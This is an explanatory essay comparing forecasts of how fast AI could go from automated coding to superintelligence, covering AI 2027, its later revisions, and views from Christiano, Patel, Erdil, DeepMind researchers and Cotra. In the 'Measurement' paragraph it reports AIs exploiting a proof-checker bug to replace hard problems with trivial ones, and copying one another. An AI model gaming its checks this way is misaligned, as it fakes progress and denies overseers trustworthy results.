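The forecaster first chooses milestones, such as an AI that can do all of a company's coding, an AI that can do all of its research, and a superintelligence. The forecaster then estimates how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI, and how many times faster the work would go with the AI available at that stage. Dividing the time by the speed-up gives the calendar time.

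Suppose people alone would need four years to get from an automated coder to an automated researcher. If the coder makes research five times as fast, the gap takes 9.6 months. But the AI improves along the way. If the speed-up rises from 5 to 25 by a steady percentage as the work advances, the first year's worth of work takes about two months, the second 1.3 months, the third 0.9 and the fourth 0.6. The total is 4.8 months. In general, if people would need time *T* and the speed-up rises from *m*₁ to *m*₂,

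calendar time = (*T* / *m*₁) × (1 − *m*₁/*m*₂) / ln(*m*₂/*m*₁)

### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

The numbers in this example come from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). It accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The forecast assumes that the first milestone arrives in March 2027 and that training compute does not grow afterwards. The table applies the formula to the forecast's central estimates.

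| Milestone | Time people alone would need to reach the next | Speed-up from AI | Time to the next by the formula | Forecast date (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years | 5 | 4.8 months | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | 3.6 months | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 | 1.9 months | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | – | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

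A superhuman coder does coding tasks 30 times as fast as an AI company's best programmer, and the company can run 30 times as many copies of it as it has researchers, using 5% of its compute. A superhuman AI researcher meets both conditions for all AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the company's typical researcher. A superintelligence has a similar lead over the best person at every cognitive task.

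The formula converts 118 years of human work into about ten months. The published simulation drew each number from a wide range and gave a median of about a year. The 80% range for closing the last gap with human work alone runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence therefore runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

The four-year figure combines several guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, and a 25% chance that people would need about two years to build suitable training tasks. They gave the remaining 60% to it taking about five years, because the training needed much more compute or the gap was a scientific problem. The fivefold speed-up is based on the assumption that writing code becomes about 100 times as fast, while people still wait for experiments and decide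 what to try next.

The later speed-ups attracted the most criticism. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* calls a 2,500-fold speed-up "colossal" (the forecast's own figure is 2,000) and asks for more detail about the activities that make up AI research. Without that detail, critics can't check which activities would slow down the rest. If the speed-up never rose above 5-fold, the 118 years of work would take almost 24 years, compared with about five years if it stopped at 25-fold.

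A fixed supply of chips makes the highest figures harder to believe. In the formula from the compute debate, with equal weights, research can go 25 times as fast only if ρ is above about −0.22, and 2,000 times as fast only if ρ is above about −0.09. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the scenario's team replies, much as Davidson does, that smarter researchers get more out of the same compute.

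The takeoff in AI 2027 is not yet due to start, so nobody can grade it directly. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026) and found that measured progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By the same arithmetic, at 75% it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further, before counting any speed-up from AI.

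### How the AI Futures Project changed its mind

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier method with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which follows AI from automated coding to automated research and then to superintelligence. Its most important quantity is research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the model, progress accelerates even on fixed hardware if taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Otherwise progress can slow until the company gets more compute.

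The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mainly because the group had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before that point. It also gave a lower probability of a fast takeoff. The April forecast had given about even odds of getting from automated coding to superintelligence within a year. With Eli Lifland's settings, the new model gave a 26% chance of doing so within a year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model left out the automation of chip design and manufacturing.

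The expected dates then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the length of coding task AI could complete was doubling faster than expected. Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder would need to complete tasks lasting one year instead of three. At one doubling every four months, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

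By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speed-up factor and estimate how long the result takes to double. If programmers work twice as fast with AI, the result is 1. After three doublings it is 8, which means they work nine times as fast as they would without AI. The new method changed the forecast only slightly.

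The large change in the forecasts came in November, after METR reported that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

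They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic's research tasks are automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
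| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These dates are close together, but most of them rest on measurements or reports from Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm one another. The February date moves later if the model must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. The lower figure in METR's range also implies a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2, not 1.7. But several of the simple extrapolations ignore further acceleration from AI, and including it would make their dates earlier.

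Lifland and colleagues also say that AI's speed-up of research is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, although in the July grading, progress on measured quantities was behind schedule. Both can be true if AI contributes more to research than expected but the research produces results more slowly than expected.

### Christiano and Patel in November 2026

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if developers do not slow down. He described such systems as much better than people at almost everything, and said people would have very little chance of controlling them.

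This forecast gives an arrival date, but it also implies a short takeoff. People still did essential parts of AI research in late 2026. If superintelligence arrived by November 2027, going from automated research to superintelligence would have to take less than a year.

Christiano was once known for his 2018 argument that takeoff would be slow. He measured takeoff by economic output, so that argument doesn't directly contradict a rapid rise in AI ability inside a company. He now thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for people to compete with. His concern had grown over the preceding few weeks. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents the new predictions as a reaction to METR's report.

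Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind over about three months. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. In his essay of 13 November, he expects AIs as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months. He expects AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, plausibly in 2027. He concluded from AI's progress in mathematics that it could make similar progress on well-defined research problems in AI, and from the METR, Anthropic and OpenAI records that the acceleration had begun.

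Patel had argued for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn on the job limited their usefulness, and he still sees large gaps. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't replace his video editor. In a reply to critics, he predicts that automated AI research will produce as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so this would be about six years of progress in one, which is fairly high but well within the range of Davidson and Houlden's simulations. His forecast assumes that AI skilled at research will find ways to give models broad abilities, which nobody has yet observed.

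### Slower forecasts

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that better AI can improve AI research but doubts that the loop can continue for long on fixed hardware. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion with Kokotajlo on 27 November, Erdil described the disputed case as perhaps ten years of progress in six months from a fixed pool of compute and real-world data. He gave this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, saying the evidence is "not sufficient to give high credence to that". His median date for full automation is 2040.

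Kokotajlo put the chance of such an explosion within three years above 50%. He expects companies to fully automate AI research in 2027, or perhaps a year or two later, and thinks the resulting acceleration would quickly remove current weaknesses, such as AI's need for so much data. His argument depends on research accelerating a great deal, which Erdil disputes. If learning efficiently from little data is one of the hard problems, AI might run out of easy ways to improve itself before solving it.

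Erdil also expects rapid change, including AI that by the end of 2027 can beat any game on the video-game store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His forecast is slower mainly because he thinks further large gains need more compute and data.

Astral Codex Ten describes an even slower view, in which compute limits AI research while factories and regulation limit AI's effects on the economy. AI would become a little more capable, automate a little more chip production, and use the new chips to improve again, so takeoff would last decades. The twenty-year essay discussed earlier makes a similar argument but predicts a shorter wait.

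Mowshowitz is between the two camps. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below, and would be surprised if none had appeared by the end of 2028. He also thinks forecasters are mostly correcting an earlier mistake, because the companies had published much of the evidence before METR's report.

### Google DeepMind's account of the paths and obstacles

Some researchers prefer not to give a date. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence:

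- companies train larger models on more data with more compute;
- researchers find a new method that replaces or greatly changes today's;
- many human-level AIs form organisations that are more capable than any member;
- AI improves the research that produces the next AI.

The routes can reinforce one another. For example, more compute would let a company run more AI researchers, whose discoveries could reduce the compute each copy needs. AIs could also improve themselves without changing any model's code, for instance by producing proofs, tools and training data that later models learn from, or by specialising and dividing up their work.

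Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware multiplies effective compute by about 1.5 a year, higher spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3. Together these multiply it by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. If the supply of chips stopped growing, only better algorithms would still increase effective compute, and a thousandfold increase would take more than six years instead of three, unless AI made algorithms improve faster.

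They list seven obstacles: shortages of data, shortages of money and natural resources, the limits of neural networks, the growing difficulty of research, weakness at forming new concepts, the difficulty of measuring superhuman ability, and deliberate slowdown.

They note that, as research gets harder, a company could take chips from other work to run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours. That would offset even the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research, though the additional researchers would still need compute for their experiments.

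New concepts may be harder for AI to produce. One argument is that a model trained only on science from before Newton would probably not reach general relativity, because people took centuries to develop the necessary ideas by observing the world. If superintelligence requires concepts that nobody has yet formed, the need for experiments could limit progress even with unlimited chips. A large group of AIs might still become superintelligent collectively, even if no single AI overcomes this weakness.

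Measurement is a more immediate problem. In one reported experiment, a group of AIs worked on increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One AI found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some objected and tried to alert the organisers. A self-improvement loop that rewarded such results would appear to make rapid progress while learning to exploit the checker. People would find this harder to detect as the real problems became too hard for them to solve.

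Genewein and colleagues conclude that self-improvement could produce explosive growth, stop quickly or fall somewhere in between. Two of them, Shane Legg and Laurent Orseau, had answered Kruel's questions fifteen years earlier, and Legg was just as uncertain then.

### Years of progress in each calendar year

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposes measuring takeoff by its effects, because people disagree about what counts as human-level or superintelligent. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. The speed of takeoff is the number of years of progress, at the average pace of the last 20 years or so, that those fields would then make in each calendar year.

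On the fast view, AI first improves its own software and becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. The AI then takes months, weeks or even days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI must also automate the factories, chips and robots it depends on. The feedback loop still accelerates, and the world becomes unrecognisable within years.

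A third group expects no takeoff. Its members think automated science would make research modestly faster, or would only keep it at its old pace as discoveries became harder. On Cotra's measure, they expect about one year of progress per year, while people who hold the fast view expect it to eventually reach hundreds. The threshold in the AI Impacts surveys, technology advancing more than ten times as fast, is on a similar scale.

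The measure avoids arguments about how to score intelligence, but it starts timing late. If the fast view is right, an AI could already be far superior to people while the measure still showed ordinary progress. The measure is also hard to apply to technologies with no past trend, because nobody knows how many years people would have needed to invent them.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

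The table compares the forecasts. Several give the chance of reaching an end point by a certain date, which implies a limit on how long takeoff would last but doesn't estimate its length directly.

| Forecast | Start | End | Time | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Far better than the best person at every cognitive task | Median about 1 year | Training compute fixed |
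| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 | Can grow |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | November 2026 | Better than top experts at nearly all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Can grow |
| Christiano, November 2026 | November 2026 | Much better than people at almost everything | About 1/3 within 1 year | Current trajectory |
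| Patel, November 2026 | AI equal to the best AI researchers | At least equal to the best experts in every field | Soon after, and by 2030 | – |
| Erdil, November 2026 | November 2026 | A software explosion, with perhaps 10 years of progress in 6 months | 10–20% within 3 years | Fixed |
| Twenty-year essay | AI that can slowly build its successors | Takeoff | At most about 20 years | Robots must build far more |
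| Genewein and colleagues, June 2026 | Equal to a typical person at most cognitive tasks | Better than tens of thousands of experts working together | No estimate | Effective compute grows about tenfold a year |
| Fast view described by Cotra | AI automates AI research | Vastly superhuman AI | Months | Software gains are enough |
| Slow view described by Cotra | AI automates science | Unrecognisable technology | Years | Grows through physical automation |

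The choice of milestones alone can change the forecast time severalfold. The April 2025 forecast gives a median of 13 months to superintelligence from a superhuman coder, nine months from a superhuman researcher, and five months from a superintelligent researcher. Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" for an AI that can fully automate AI research, and by that definition the same forecast gives four months from the superhuman coder.

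Genewein and colleagues define a much wider gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. Their human-level AI need only match a typical person, while their superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of experts working together on a problem for ten years, and do so in a tenth of the time. Patel's end point is much lower, an AI that equals the best expert in every field but need not surpass any of them. Cotra notes that people who expect human-level AI within a year or two often mean a relatively weak system, which makes the takeoff they predict seem longer.

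A milestone's definition can change while its name stays the same. In April 2025, a "superhuman AI researcher" had to work 30 times as fast as the best person, with 30 times as many copies as the company had researchers. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project used the term for roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers working without people over the world's best human researchers working without AI. A company might make that choice before its AI met the older standard.

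Different definitions explain only part of the spread. The AI Futures Project's April and December 2025 forecasts used similar start and end points for takeoff, but the probability of a takeoff within a year fell from about 50% to 30%, mostly because of a new model of how AI affects research. Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed the same event over the same three years, but Kokotajlo gave it a probability above 50% and Erdil gave it 10–20%. They disagree about whether software can keep improving by many factors of ten without more chips.
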